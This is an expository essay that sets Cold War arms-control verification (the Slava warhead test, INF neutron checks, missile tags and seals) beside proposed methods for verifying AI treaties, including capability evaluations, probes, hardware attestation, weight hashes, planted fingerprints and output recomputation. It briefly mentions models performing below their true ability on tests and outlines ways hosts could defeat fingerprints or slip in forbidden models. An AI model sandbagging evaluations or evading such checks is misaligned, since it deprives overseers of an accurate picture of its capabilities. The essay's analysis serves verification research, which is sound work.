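The detection at 76 metres is weaker evidence than it looks. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so the signal should have been about a sixth as strong as at 30 metres, or roughly one count a second. Fetter and von Hippel give a similar figure in *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead*. Chance probably accounts for some of the signal above that level. On the closer pass, the reading for a zone at the end of the ship was also almost exactly at its threshold, although the hosts had declared no warhead there.

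Belyaev and colleagues gave the system's design range as 100 to 150 metres. They also reported that the Soviet Navy had flown it past NATO warships in 1978 and 1979 and had detected nuclear weapons on several American ships, including the aircraft carrier *America*. If so, the US Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons was already hiding less from Moscow than from the public and foreign ports.

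Two of the seven instruments the scientists tried failed. A large gamma detector, in a truck on the deck of a vessel steaming alongside, picked up radiation from the *Slava* but could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from that of the ship's steel. A gamma-ray telescope on shore was too far away to find anything, although its operators said it had located the warhead from about 12 metres in port a few days earlier.

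### What the experiment left untested

The *Slava* was close to the best case for a detector. Its launch tubes stood in the open above the deck, the warhead was unshielded, everyone knew where it was, and the hosts provided only one type of warhead. American and Soviet scientists who reviewed the results agreed that these methods would make it extremely difficult or impossible to detect warheads that were shielded, near a ship's nuclear reactor, or free of both plutonium-240 and uranium-232, an impurity that gives off an unusually penetrating gamma ray.

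The American team thought inspectors could detect shielding inside a launch tube. A thick layer of tungsten, placed in a 12-centimetre gap in the tube, would have hidden the *Slava*'s warhead. But inspectors could have found the tungsten by looking inside or by shining gamma rays through the tube and measuring how many came out.

Moving the weapon is harder to counter. OTA worried that a crew might hide missiles below deck. George Lewis, one of the physicists who had challenged the Navy's view of verification in *Science*, was aboard the *Slava*. Cochran reported that Lewis thought no surface warship could take an assembled cruise missile below unless someone cut through the deck. If Lewis was right, the remaining hiding places would be submarines, which carry their missiles inside the hull, and storage sites on land, where warheads could be kept. Cochran accepted that a country could defeat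 shipboard detectors by leaving its warheads ashore until a crisis. He wanted to combine detectors with other measures, including checks at ports and seals on missile canisters.

The experiment did not change the American position. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Cochran that no effective verification regime for these weapons had been found. The test on the *Slava* had shown that inspectors could identify a warhead from a few metres away if they knew where it was. Powell's objection concerned warheads hidden elsewhere, and a short-range detector is little help in finding those.

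### What the gamma rays gave away

A detector that can identify a warhead may also reveal how it works. To find out how much, the American team built computer models of the warhead and adjusted them until they matched the measurements. Many designs matched, with plutonium weights anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms, and a change in one part of the model could be offset by changes in others. The team concluded that a measurement of less than an hour from a few positions could not reveal sensitive details.

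Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. According to Cochran, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, searched a library of American designs for the ones that best fit the *Slava* data. He was told that they had identified the general type of warhead. He did not think this harmed Soviet security. But his team had assumed an analyst with no prior knowledge of warhead design, and the people most likely to study such data are warhead designers.

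Even the American team's analysis revealed something about Soviet industry that was unrelated to whether the tube held a nuclear missile. Uranium-232 does not occur in natural uranium, so its presence showed that the Soviet Union was making warheads with uranium that had already been through a reactor.

The team proposed a simple remedy, a detector that records gamma rays only in a few narrow energy bands. Inspectors would learn whether uranium-235 or plutonium-239 was present and little more. The choice of bands matters, however, because one of the four the team suggested was the uranium-232 signal, which would again have revealed the reactor.

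### One warhead or three

By the time the scientists boarded the *Slava*, the two governments were already preparing to use radiation measurements under the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union wanted to convert some bases for the banned SS-20 missile into bases for the permitted SS-25. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters, and the United States worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an official history of the inspections, describes how inspectors told the missiles apart by the pattern of neutrons coming from their canisters. The patterns differed because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one.

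The inspectors did not have to calculate what either pattern should look like. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base of each kind and measured real missiles. The two governments then wrote the procedure into the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which they signed in December 1989. It worked as follows:

1. The Soviet side presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans chose two of each to measure.
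2. The two sides recorded neutron levels at 73 or more points around each canister. They then opened one SS-20 canister and one SS-25 canister to confirm that each held the declared missile.
3. In later inspections, the team measured each SS-25 canister at up to 14 of those points.
4. If every reading was within 50 percent of the SS-25 benchmark, the missile passed. If any reading was further off, the Soviet side had to open the canister.
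5. Whatever the readings, the inspectors also chose one canister at the base for the Soviet side to open.

The 50 percent margin was generous, but the inspectors only had to tell one warhead from three. If a reading was odd, the two sides could settle the question with a more conclusive test, by opening the canister and looking inside.

Each side also had to trust the instrument. The Americans brought three detectors into the country, and the Soviet side chose one to buy. It could study that detector for 30 days before deciding whether to allow the model's use. The other two stayed in tamper-proof containers between inspections.

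At the Votkinsk missile plant, the inspectors relied on an X-ray scanner instead. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the same history, explains that the SS-20 and SS-25 had similar first stages, but the second stage measured 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. The Americans installed the scanner by the railway track and pulled each wagon past it.

The scanner could have produced an image of the whole missile, but the memorandum limited it to the second stage, with a margin of 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. The Soviet side could shield the rest. Small radiation detectors on the outside of the wagon showed whether the beam had gone beyond the agreed area. If the image covered too much, the Americans had to erase it and start again. They could also choose eight canisters a year for the Soviet side to open, as a check on the scanner.

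This arrangement produced its own disputes. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2026), from an American institute that has long criticised arms control agreements, describes how a new version of the SS-25 left Votkinsk and Moscow refused to let inspectors apply the full procedures to it. The governments settled this by replacing the right to image the canister's contents with a right to "selective imaging". NIPP considers this an amendment of the treaty that the Senate never approved. Limits on what inspectors may see depend on the object's design, so a new design can reopen the negotiation.

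### Enough to settle the question and no more

The INF measurements worked because the negotiators asked only whether the canister's contents resembled an SS-25. *Arms control treaty verification*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, states the general rule for images of warheads: inspectors need enough information to verify the treaty, but should avoid unnecessary information that would make the inspection overly intrusive.

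*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that this kind of measurement was the only INF verification provision that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. According to Göttsche and Kirchner (2017), verification still meant checking missiles and bombers, and treaties counted warheads only indirectly. They surveyed methods for the attribute approach, in which the two sides agree on a few properties that a warhead must have, such as the presence of plutonium or a minimum mass of it, and an instrument checks for them. The instrument can report yes or no without showing inspectors the underlying data.

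The question would have been even simpler for SLCMs, because a conventional missile contains no nuclear warhead material. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the INF neutron detectors under START and New START to confirm declarations that objects were non-nuclear. The two countries therefore had an instrument they both accepted, and it could have shown whether any SLCM within its range was nuclear.

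### How testers measure a capability

No instrument picks up a capability from outside an AI model. Testers have to get the model to do something and judge the result. Researchers call this a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose a treaty forbids models that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The testers might proceed like this:

1. They specify the harm, including who would use the model, against what kind of network and with what resources.
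2. They build tasks that stand in for it, such as a practice network with known weaknesses.
3. They have human specialists attempt the same tasks, and set a score above which the model counts as forbidden.
4. They give the model instructions, tools and time, and record how often it succeeds.
5. They improve the set-up and repeat the test until further changes stop raising the score.
6. They train the model further on similar tasks and test it again.

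Each step requires a judgment that has no counterpart in the neutron measurements. The stand-in tasks may be too easy or may test the wrong thing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that doing well on a reasoning task does not show that a model can plan reliably, use tools or adapt when something goes wrong. Testers can also underestimate a model, because several moderate abilities can add up to a serious one in a well-designed system. The relevance of a test result depends on whether the ability carries over to the tools and permissions the model would have in real use.

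*FUSE* (2026) reviews many such tests, from multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge to long practical tasks that METR, an independent evaluation group, sets for models working on their own. It finds that existing tests tend to be specific to one company or capability, and that nobody can combine the results into a single profile of a model. Two governments would have the same trouble. The INF inspectors had an agreed benchmark because both sides had stood beside the same missiles and signed the same readings, whereas AI developers largely choose their own tests.

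### What better elicitation reveals

The set-up in steps 4 to 6 can decide the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites the evaluation group Apollo Research's finding that models which fail a task on a bare prompt, with no tools, often succeed once testers give them a better set-up. The British government's AI Security Institute treats any single test result as a snapshot for the same reason. Inspectors can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin to a raw score, because the gain from a better set-up depends on the model, the task and the tools.

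Some of the gain comes simply from trying repeatedly. If a model solves a task on 5 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64 percent chance of solving the task at least once in 20 tries. A report could accurately give either figure for the same model, but the second is the one that matters for tasks where the user can easily recognise success, such as getting into a network.

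Fine-tuning goes further than changing the prompt because it changes the model itself. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) explains that testers need it because prompting may miss the worst that a model can do, especially if its weights are public and anyone can train it for a harmful purpose. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. If a dangerous capability still doesn't appear, the developer has a stronger case that the model is safe.

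Fine-tuning makes a treaty hard to draft because it can bring out something a model already half knows or teach it something new, and there is no sharp line between the two. With enough training on the right material, many harmless models might reach the forbidden score. A treaty that counted every capability a model could acquire would therefore forbid nearly all models, but ignoring fine-tuning would permit models that someone could make dangerous in an afternoon. Negotiators would have to set a budget for fine-tuning, such as a fixed amount of computing, number of expert hours and collection of training material. The treaty would then limit the best score anyone could reach within that budget.

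### Why a failed test proves so little

By that definition, a capability is the highest score across all the set-ups that the budget allows. Testers can try only some of them, so the best score they find is a lower limit on the model's capability. More testing can raise that limit but never lower it. Even a success is conclusive only if the answer wasn't in the model's training data.

Repeating the same test helps only a little. If a model fails a task 300 times out of 300 in one set-up, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its success rate there is below 1 percent. But the rate could still be 0.5 percent, and at that rate someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The 300 failures also don't show how the model would perform in a better set-up developed later.

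A model or its developer may also make it perform below its true ability, which weakens a negative result further.

Testers may not notice that their elicitation has failed. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines methods for drawing out what a model knows when nobody has an answer key. Researchers usually check such methods on familiar problems with known answers, which can make the methods look better than they are. On the problems that matter, where people can't check the answers, a method may fail unnoticed until it fails catastrophically. Inspectors would have the same difficulty with models that know more than the inspectors do. They can score a model on a network whose weaknesses they planted, but they would find it harder to score an attack that no human specialist has thought of.

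Radiation measurements have a similar weakness on their own, since a detector may pick up nothing either because there is no warhead or because a shield blocks the radiation. But inspectors can X-ray the canister to look for a shield, and open it if they are still unsure. Nobody has an equivalent second check to show why a model failed a capability test.

A negative result can still be useful if testers claim only that a skilled team with a given budget, using the methods known in December 2026, could not get the model to do a particular thing. This gives some assurance against an adversary with a smaller budget, but less as methods improve, so inspectors would have to repeat the tests throughout the agreement. These weaknesses are one reason many proposed rules use the amount of training computation as a stand-in for capability.

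### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research might one day supply the missing second test. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, which researchers can record and search for patterns. They often train a small separate program, called a probe, to guess from these numbers what the text is about or whether a statement in it is true. If the probe guesses well on new examples, the model represents that information internally.

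Probes would be most valuable to an inspector for explaining why a model fails a test. A probe might show that a model represents the correct answers about a pathogen even though it gives useless ones. Like finding tungsten in a launch tube, this would justify a closer look. Probes might also help check a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model.

But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model can use it to carry out a long task. A probe that finds nothing is even weaker evidence that the information is absent, because it may test for the wrong pattern. Nuclear inspectors also have a fixed signature to look for, which AI researchers lack. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at 186 keV no matter which country built the warhead. A model's knowledge of viruses has no such signature, so researchers may have to find it again in each new model, and further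 training can change it. Fujimoto and Benz doubted that these methods could yet convince experts in general, and two rival governments would be harder to convince.

### Testing a rival's model without seeing its weights

A government will not hand its best model to a rival, since the rival could copy it. The rival will not hand over its test questions either, because the developer could train the model to handle them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an acceptable test must examine the model that the developer actually uses, let both sides protect their secrets, and measure what it is meant to measure.

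The proposed solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. The developer would load the weights and the inspectors would load their questions, both encrypted. The processor would run the test, release only the agreed result, and issue a signed digital fingerprint of the weights and code. If the developer also ran its public or military service inside such an environment, inspectors could compare fingerprints to confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested.

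This resembles the narrow-band detector that the *Slava* team proposed, because the equipment would handle secret data and report only a small part of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the problem as nearly solved in theory for basic tests. In practice, existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. The host country would keep the processor in its own building and have laboratories and plenty of time to attack it. INF inspectors could reassure their hosts by selling them a neutron detector to take apart, but checking a modern AI chip for hidden functions is much harder because it has billions of transistors.

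Fingerprints are also hard to use in practice because they change completely if the developer alters a single weight, and developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. More elaborate records might let inspectors recognize a slightly altered copy of a model. Inspectors would then have to decide how much alteration to allow before retesting it, and even a little fine-tuning can greatly change what a model does.

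Secrecy also makes the test worse, because good elicitation takes trial and error. Testers read the model's answers, work out what went wrong and change the set-up. If they see only a final score, they can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or misunderstood the instructions. But seeing every answer may teach them things about the model that the treaty doesn't cover, and with enough answers they could train an imitation of it. Some answers, such as a working plan for an attack, would also be dangerous in themselves. The *Slava*'s hosts could allow ten minutes because that was enough to identify plutonium, whereas no one can say how many questions are enough to find a capability.

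Even a perfect test covers only the models that a government presents for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that checks on a model's behaviour would not reveal large deployments that the public never sees, such as a disinformation operation or a system for cyberattacks. They also would not show how the developer trained the model, which other governments may want to know. The paper therefore proposes combining more than 20 mechanisms in six layers, so that inspectors can also check what large data centres are running.

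## Tags and seals: marking the permitted items

Opening a canister or running a full set of capability tests is slow and exposes secrets, so inspectors prefer to do it only once per item. Tags and seals are meant to make that possible. A tag is a mark that nobody can copy, and it identifies a missile as one that inspectors have already checked. A seal shows whether anyone has opened the missile or its canister since. On later visits, inspectors need only check the tag and seal.

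### From the depot to the ship

OTA sketched how this might work under a treaty that banned nuclear SLCMs and allowed conventional ones:

1. Each country declares its SLCMs and brings them to a special verification facility on shore.
2. Inspectors measure each missile's radiation there to confirm that it is conventional.
3. They attach a tag to the missile or its canister and record the tag's pattern or number.
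4. They seal the canister, and the missile goes back to the fleet.
5. On later inspections they read the tags and check the seals.

The special facility would keep foreign inspectors out of missile factories and the areas where the Navy handled its other weapons. A total ban on nuclear SLCMs also meant that no missile inspected there should have a nuclear warhead, so neither side had to fear that a detector would reveal a warhead's design. The two sides might still have had to restrict X-rays to protect details of the conventional missiles.

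The last step was harder. Inspectors could avoid boarding warships by reading tags at loading piers or maintenance depots, but a cheater could then load untagged missiles somewhere else. OTA concluded that the scheme would also need inspections on board to ensure that every deployed missile had passed through the facility.

The seal matters as much as the tag. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, gave the example of a tag glued to the fender of a tank. However firmly the tag stuck, the owner could unbolt the fender and attach it to one tank after another to get them past the inspectors. The turret would be a better place for the tag because it is hard to move and makes up a large part of the tank's value. A missile canister is more like the fender, since an unsealed canister with a valid tag could be used to carry any number of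 illegal missiles in and out of inspected sites.

### Glitter and glass fibre

The best-developed tag was a patch of glitter. A technician would spread clear epoxy mixed with tiny reflective flakes on the missile or canister, and the flakes would set at random depths and angles. Inspectors would photograph the patch under light from several directions. Each direction makes different flakes shine, so a forger would have to match the position and tilt of every flake. The photographs could be public because the tag's security depended on the pattern being hard to reproduce. But an inspector had to stand next to the missile to read the tag.

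Fetter and Garwin also described electronic tags that inspectors could read with an infrared beam from a few tens of metres away. Each tag would store a list of secret numbers. It would transmit one number at each reading and then erase it, so a host who recorded the exchange could not forge the next reply. To prevent the host from relaying the inspectors' signal to a genuine tag on another missile, the reply would have to include the time and the tag's location.

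One suggested seal was a mesh woven from a single continuous optical fibre and wrapped around the canister. Cutting the fibre would interrupt the light running through it, and the tag's electronics would record the interruption. The gaps in the mesh would be large enough for technicians to adjust small parts but too small for anyone to take the missile out. OTA thought it might be possible to design the mesh so that the missile could still launch through it.

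A tag must not put the weapon at risk, for example by giving an enemy a signal to aim at. To reassure the hosts, Fetter and Garwin proposed supplying twice as many tags as the treaty required and letting the hosts choose half of them to take apart. They thought a tag might acceptably cost as much as a few percent of the weapon's price. Three percent of a $1.3 million Tomahawk would be about $39,000.

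OTA called tags and seals "a relatively immature technology". Only the glitter tag had been fully developed and tested by a team of experts who tried to defeat it. Seals for cruise missile canisters were still at an early stage. The two governments would also have had to agree on where to attach the devices, where to read them, and how to stop inspectors from learning other things while reading them.

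Tags had come close to adoption for mobile ballistic missiles. American negotiators demonstrated the glitter tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989, and OTA's *Verification Technologies* (1990) still listed "authentic tags on certain missiles and launchers" among the items the United States would probably have to monitor under START. The negotiators then rejected the idea, even though these missiles were a more promising case than SLCMs because they are much larger and their production has a choke point. Fetter and Garwin, who favoured tags, had warned that an agreement with tags would be far more detailed and harder to negotiate, and that governments could use the technical discussion to avoid more basic disagreements.

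A government may refuse to let anyone glue a foreign device to its nuclear warheads. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* addresses this objection by reviving the "Buddy Tag", which Sandia National Laboratories first proposed in the early 1990s. The tag stays separate from the warhead, and inspectors arrive at short notice to check that tags and warheads match one to one.

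### What an untagged missile proves

Without tags, inspectors have to enforce a numerical limit by counting. Suppose they find 30 missiles at one base in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. They may have seen 120 different missiles, or they may have counted some more than once. Counting at every base on the same day would settle the question, but it would take a great many inspectors and reveal the location of every missile at the same time.

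Tags let each missile be judged without counting the others. Fetter and Garwin described this as turning a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items. A single untagged missile is a violation, whether an inspector finds it in a depot or a passer-by photographs it after a train crash. Nobody has to measure its radiation, and the owner can't excuse it by claiming it is conventional, because a legal conventional missile would have a tag.

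Tagging SLCMs was politically difficult because every conventional missile would need a tag too, and American officials did not want a treaty to affect them.

Reading a glitter tag takes time, so inspectors would probably check a random sample. Suppose a country has 400 missiles at its declared sites and 20 of them are illegal, with forged tags or broken seals. The inspectors pick 40. The chance that the first is legal is 380 in 400, the chance that the next is also legal is 379 in 399, and so on. Multiplying all 40 fractions gives about a 12 percent chance that every missile in the sample is legal, so the inspectors have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one illegal missile. The table shows how this changes with the size of the violation and of the sample.

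| Illegal missiles among the 400 | Missiles checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 88% |
| 20 | 80 | 99% |
| 5 | 40 | 41% |
| 1 | 40 | 10% |
| None, because all 20 are hidden elsewhere | 40 | 0% |

The last row is the hidden stockpile again. Random sampling cannot detect missiles outside the group being sampled, so even checking all 400 would miss them.

Fetter and Garwin worked through a case in which inspectors search an area instead of working from a list. A country hides 100 untagged mobile missiles in a deployment zone. Each inspection covers 1 percent of the zone and has a 20 percent chance of spotting any missile there. If the missiles are scattered, four inspections a year would have an 80 percent chance of exposing the violation within two years. If the country parked all 100 in the same 1 percent of the zone, eight inspections would have only about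 an 8 percent chance of visiting it.

Tags would still make a hidden stockpile more expensive. Untagged missiles could not go to declared sites for repair or testing, so the cheater would need a second, secret set of facilities and more people who knew about them. But Fetter and Garwin doubted that inspectors would find an untagged missile on a visit, because a government that knew one was in the building would delay or refuse the inspection. Other governments would then have to decide how to interpret the refusal, and tags might make this harder, because the world could come to accept only an untagged missile as proof of cheating.

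### Hashes and planted phrases

The corresponding rule for AI would allow a monitored data centre to run only registered models. Inspectors who found an unregistered model would not have to test what it could do.

The simplest tag is a cryptographic hash of the weights, which inspectors would use to compare a tested model with the one in service. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash.

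A hash of a model's weights is in some ways better than a glitter tag. Nobody can move a hash from one model to another, because inspectors recalculate it from the weights each time. A developer can also register a hash without handing over the weights. But every copy of a model has the same hash, so a register of hashes cannot limit the number of copies the way tags could limit the number of missiles.

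Inspectors must also make sure that the file they hash is the file the computer then runs. A host could present the registered model for checking and then load a different one. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes preventing this by doing the check on the graphics processing unit (GPU) that will run the model. GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, can also calculate the hashes faster than a server's main processor. The faster check works on existing hardware, but a version in which the hardware is used to authenticate the result requires a newer generation of Intel's security technology.

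A register also needs a definition of what belongs in it. Fetter and Garwin imagined an inspector who finds an armed man in uniform without a soldier's tag and is told that he is a policeman. Similarly, a large data centre may run spam filters, translation systems and weather models alongside its chatbots, and the treaty would have to specify which need tags. Models in training are also hard to register, because each training step changes the weights and therefore the hash. A register would suit finished models in public or military use better than research.

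Finished models are a problem too, because developers routinely quantise them, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. This changes the hash, though the model behaves much as before.

Some researchers have therefore developed tags that survive such changes. They also call these fingerprints, but they work differently from a hash. The owner trains the model to give a particular odd reply to a secret phrase, and anyone who knows the phrase can later test whether a suspect model is a copy. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), the planted replies survived quantisation, and most also survived fine-tuning on general instructions or on medical conversations. *DNF* (2026) reports that fine-tuning wiped out the fingerprints of another scheme, HashChain, while those of a third, IF, still worked every time. *KinGuard* (2026) found a version of IF unreliable after fine-tuning, though KinGuard's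 own design held up better.

Those tests mostly involved ordinary modifications. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) considered someone who runs the model and wants to defeat the fingerprint. Its attacks completely bypassed ten recent schemes while leaving the model useful. This test is the relevant one for a treaty because the government under inspection would be running the model. Planted fingerprints are also designed for an owner who suspects theft, but under a treaty the owner is the suspect, so the inspectors would have to plant the phrase themselves and keep it secret.

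A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning would remain even if someone fine-tuned the model to be dangerous, so a model that should no longer be approved would keep a valid tag.

### Chips that report what they run

A hash is useful only if inspectors can trust whatever calculates it. In remote attestation, which trusted execution environments use to produce their signed fingerprints, the chip calculates the hash. Each processor leaves the factory with a secret key that its owner is not supposed to be able to extract. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the result with the key. An inspector in another country can check the signature against the manufacturer's records and the hash against a list of approved software. If that software hashes the weights before running them, the signed report can cover the model too.

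Until recently this worked mainly on CPUs, which are too slow for the largest models. In April, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) described the approach as practical for smaller models, but not for frontier systems until protection covered GPUs. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described protected systems with several GPUs, in which the hardware also encrypts the data passing between them. The GPUs release their session keys only after the attestation checks succeed.

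Attestation and the encrypted link between the processors add little delay. In *EnclaveX* (2026), attesting a central processor and an Nvidia H200 GPU took about 1.2 seconds on a pre-production system. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), encrypting the link between the two chips slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7 percent and barely slows one with 70 billion.

According to the same survey, manufacturers achieved these figures by moving towards designs with very low overhead but less resistance to physical attack. That trade-off suits a company renting computers from a cloud provider better than an inspector whose host may attack the chips. Trusting the signature also requires trusting the manufacturer, so a government that suspected Nvidia or Intel of helping the US government would have little reason to believe their certificates.

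Inspectors could respond by sealing the servers, much as they would have sealed missile canisters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still need to design and manufacture. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that the hardware need not be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors apply this standard to their own seals. Fetter and Garwin made the same point about missile tags, which could be removable as long as inspectors could tell that someone had removed them.

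A stricter kind of chip would work only with a valid licence. In one design that Ansari reviews, engineers scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls part of the circuitry the chip needs, checks the licence and counts down an allowance of computation. Together the blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100. If the licence also contained a list of approved hashes, the chip could in principle be restricted to registered models.

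Nobody has built a working prototype of such metering hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and another 4 years to get it into enough data centres. If they started in December 2026, it would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that already exist would not have it. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature, which is close to what OTA concluded about tags in 1992.

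### Recomputing a sample of the answers

Inspectors can also use a data centre's answers to check which model it is running, without relying on the data centre's chips. They take a sample of the answers, run the declared model on the same prompts on a computer they trust, and compare the results.

The difficulty is that one model can give many answers to the same prompt. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they usually choose each token partly at random. Switching off the randomness does not fully solve the problem, because computers round numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many other requests the GPU is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt with no random choice produced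 80 different answers.

Their solution is to make the random part repeatable. For each possible next token, the model calculates a score *s*. The software adds a random number *g*, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Inspectors who know the seed can generate the same random numbers, which leaves only small rounding differences between their totals and the developer's. For each token that the developer reported, they calculate:

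gap = (highest value of *s* + *Tg* for any token) − (*s* + *Tg* for the reported token)

The gap is zero if the inspectors would have picked the same token. It is usually small if rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and tends to be larger if the developer used another model or other settings. The inspectors average the gaps over many tokens and raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold they set beforehand from runs they know to be honest.

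In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then introduced deliberate faults. With about 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A subtler change, which reduced the precision of the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from several types of GPU, rounding differences grew, and for one of the three models the method could no longer reliably detect a small change in sampling temperature.

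Only the inspectors do extra computing. A model can process a finished text about three to five times as fast as it can write one, so recomputing 1 percent of a data centre's answers would take roughly 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the computing that produced them. The cryptographic alternative, a zero-knowledge proof, would let inspectors confirm an answer without seeing the weights, but it is far too slow. By one estimate that Karvonen and colleagues quote, preparing and proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days for a model with only 13 billion weights.

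The inspectors also have to copy the developer's software in detail. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of a program that skips the random draw when only one token is left to choose from. If the inspectors' program draws a number anyway, the two sequences of random numbers go out of step, and honest answers after that point may look false. Developers could avoid much of the trouble by making their systems fully repeatable, but that means forcing the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, which slows it down. *LLM-42* (2026) tries to reduce the slowdown by letting the GPU work quickly, checking the tokens before the user sees them, and redoing those that fail.

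A rare substitution is harder to catch than these accuracy figures suggest. If one answer in 1,000 comes from a forbidden model, a random sample of 3,000 answers will contain three such answers on average and has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. But if the inspectors set their threshold so that 1 percent of honest answers trigger an alarm, they will also get about 30 false alarms. They would need longer answers or a stricter threshold to tell the substitutions from the false alarms. Fetter and Garwin had the same concern about missile tags and warned that a host might deliberately cause false alarms before moving illegal weapons.

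Karvonen and colleagues also tested a faster method that compares compressed records of the model's intermediate numbers. It detected 4-bit quantisation from only two tokens. It has a serious weakness for treaty use, because a developer could write the text with a forbidden model, run it through the declared model, and hand over a genuine record. Using the shared seed makes this much harder, because the declared model must also have been likely to choose those exact tokens.

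The main experiments used models with 8 to 30 billion weights and introduced faults by changing precision, temperature, seed and sampling. A cheater might instead use a fine-tuned model that gives the same answers as the declared one except on a few forbidden subjects. Inspectors would notice only if their sample included those subjects. They would also need a copy of the weights, which a developer would release only to a computer that both sides guarded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes small trusted clusters for this purpose, but none exist yet. Answers from an undeclared data centre, like missiles in a secret warehouse, would never enter the sample.

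### The same hash, a different capability

Once inspectors seal a conventional missile, nobody can put a nuclear warhead in it without breaking the seal, so the radiation check remains valid. Sealing a model's weights does not keep a capability test valid in the same way.

Suppose that in January a model fails a test of breaking into computer networks, and inspectors register its hash. In June, a user with better tools and a better prompt may get the model to succeed, although its hash is the same. Or suppose a developer fine-tunes a registered model to improve its French. The new hash is not on the register, so inspectors must treat the model as a violation or test it again, even though it is probably no more dangerous than before.

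| Change | Hash of the weights | Planted fingerprint | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantising the weights | Changes | Often survives | Usually changes little |
| Fine-tuning on French | Changes | Often survives | Usually changes little |
| Fine-tuning on network attacks | Changes | Often survives | May rise |
| Better tools, prompts or more attempts | Stays the same | Stays the same | May rise |

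Neither tag matches the last column of the table. A strict treaty could require a new test whenever the hash changed. This would catch dangerous fine-tuning in monitored data centres, but it would also require many unnecessary tests and would still miss the case in the last row.

Inspectors could seal more of the system. Attestation covers the software that a machine loads as well as the weights, so a developer could include the standing instructions, the list of permitted tools and a limit on the number of attempts. Any change to these would show up in the signed report. But users write their own prompts after the machine has started, and they can run the tools on their own computers, sending the model questions and acting on its replies. This may look like an ordinary conversation from the data centre.

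*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that knowing an AI agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it, and calls what is missing "capability attestation". A chip cannot provide this by hashing a model's files, because the files do not state what the model can do. Someone has to test the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that even when a test score is verified, the rule behind the test may not address the danger that worried the governments.

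Because methods of testing improve, a registration would also need an expiry date, even if the weights never changed.

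## Declarations without inspection

Detectors, tags and seals all require inspectors to get close to the missiles, and the US Navy did not want inspectors on its ships. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, lists this resistance among the reasons that larger arms cuts stalled around the Washington summit of 1990. For nuclear SLCMs, the two governments agreed only to tell each other how many they planned to deploy, with no inspections to check the numbers.

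Yuri Nazarkin, who became head of the Soviet delegation in April 1989, describes in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* how the two sides reached their agreement on SLCMs. The United States was willing to limit SLCMs, but only outside the treaty. The Soviet Union accepted that but still wanted the limit to be legally binding. Nazarkin and his American counterpart, Richard Burt, privately discussed possible compromises, and in December 1989 the *New York Times* reported on their conversations. Nazarkin's superiors reprimanded him for straying from his instructions, but the final deal followed the lines he and Burt had discussed.

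### What each side promised

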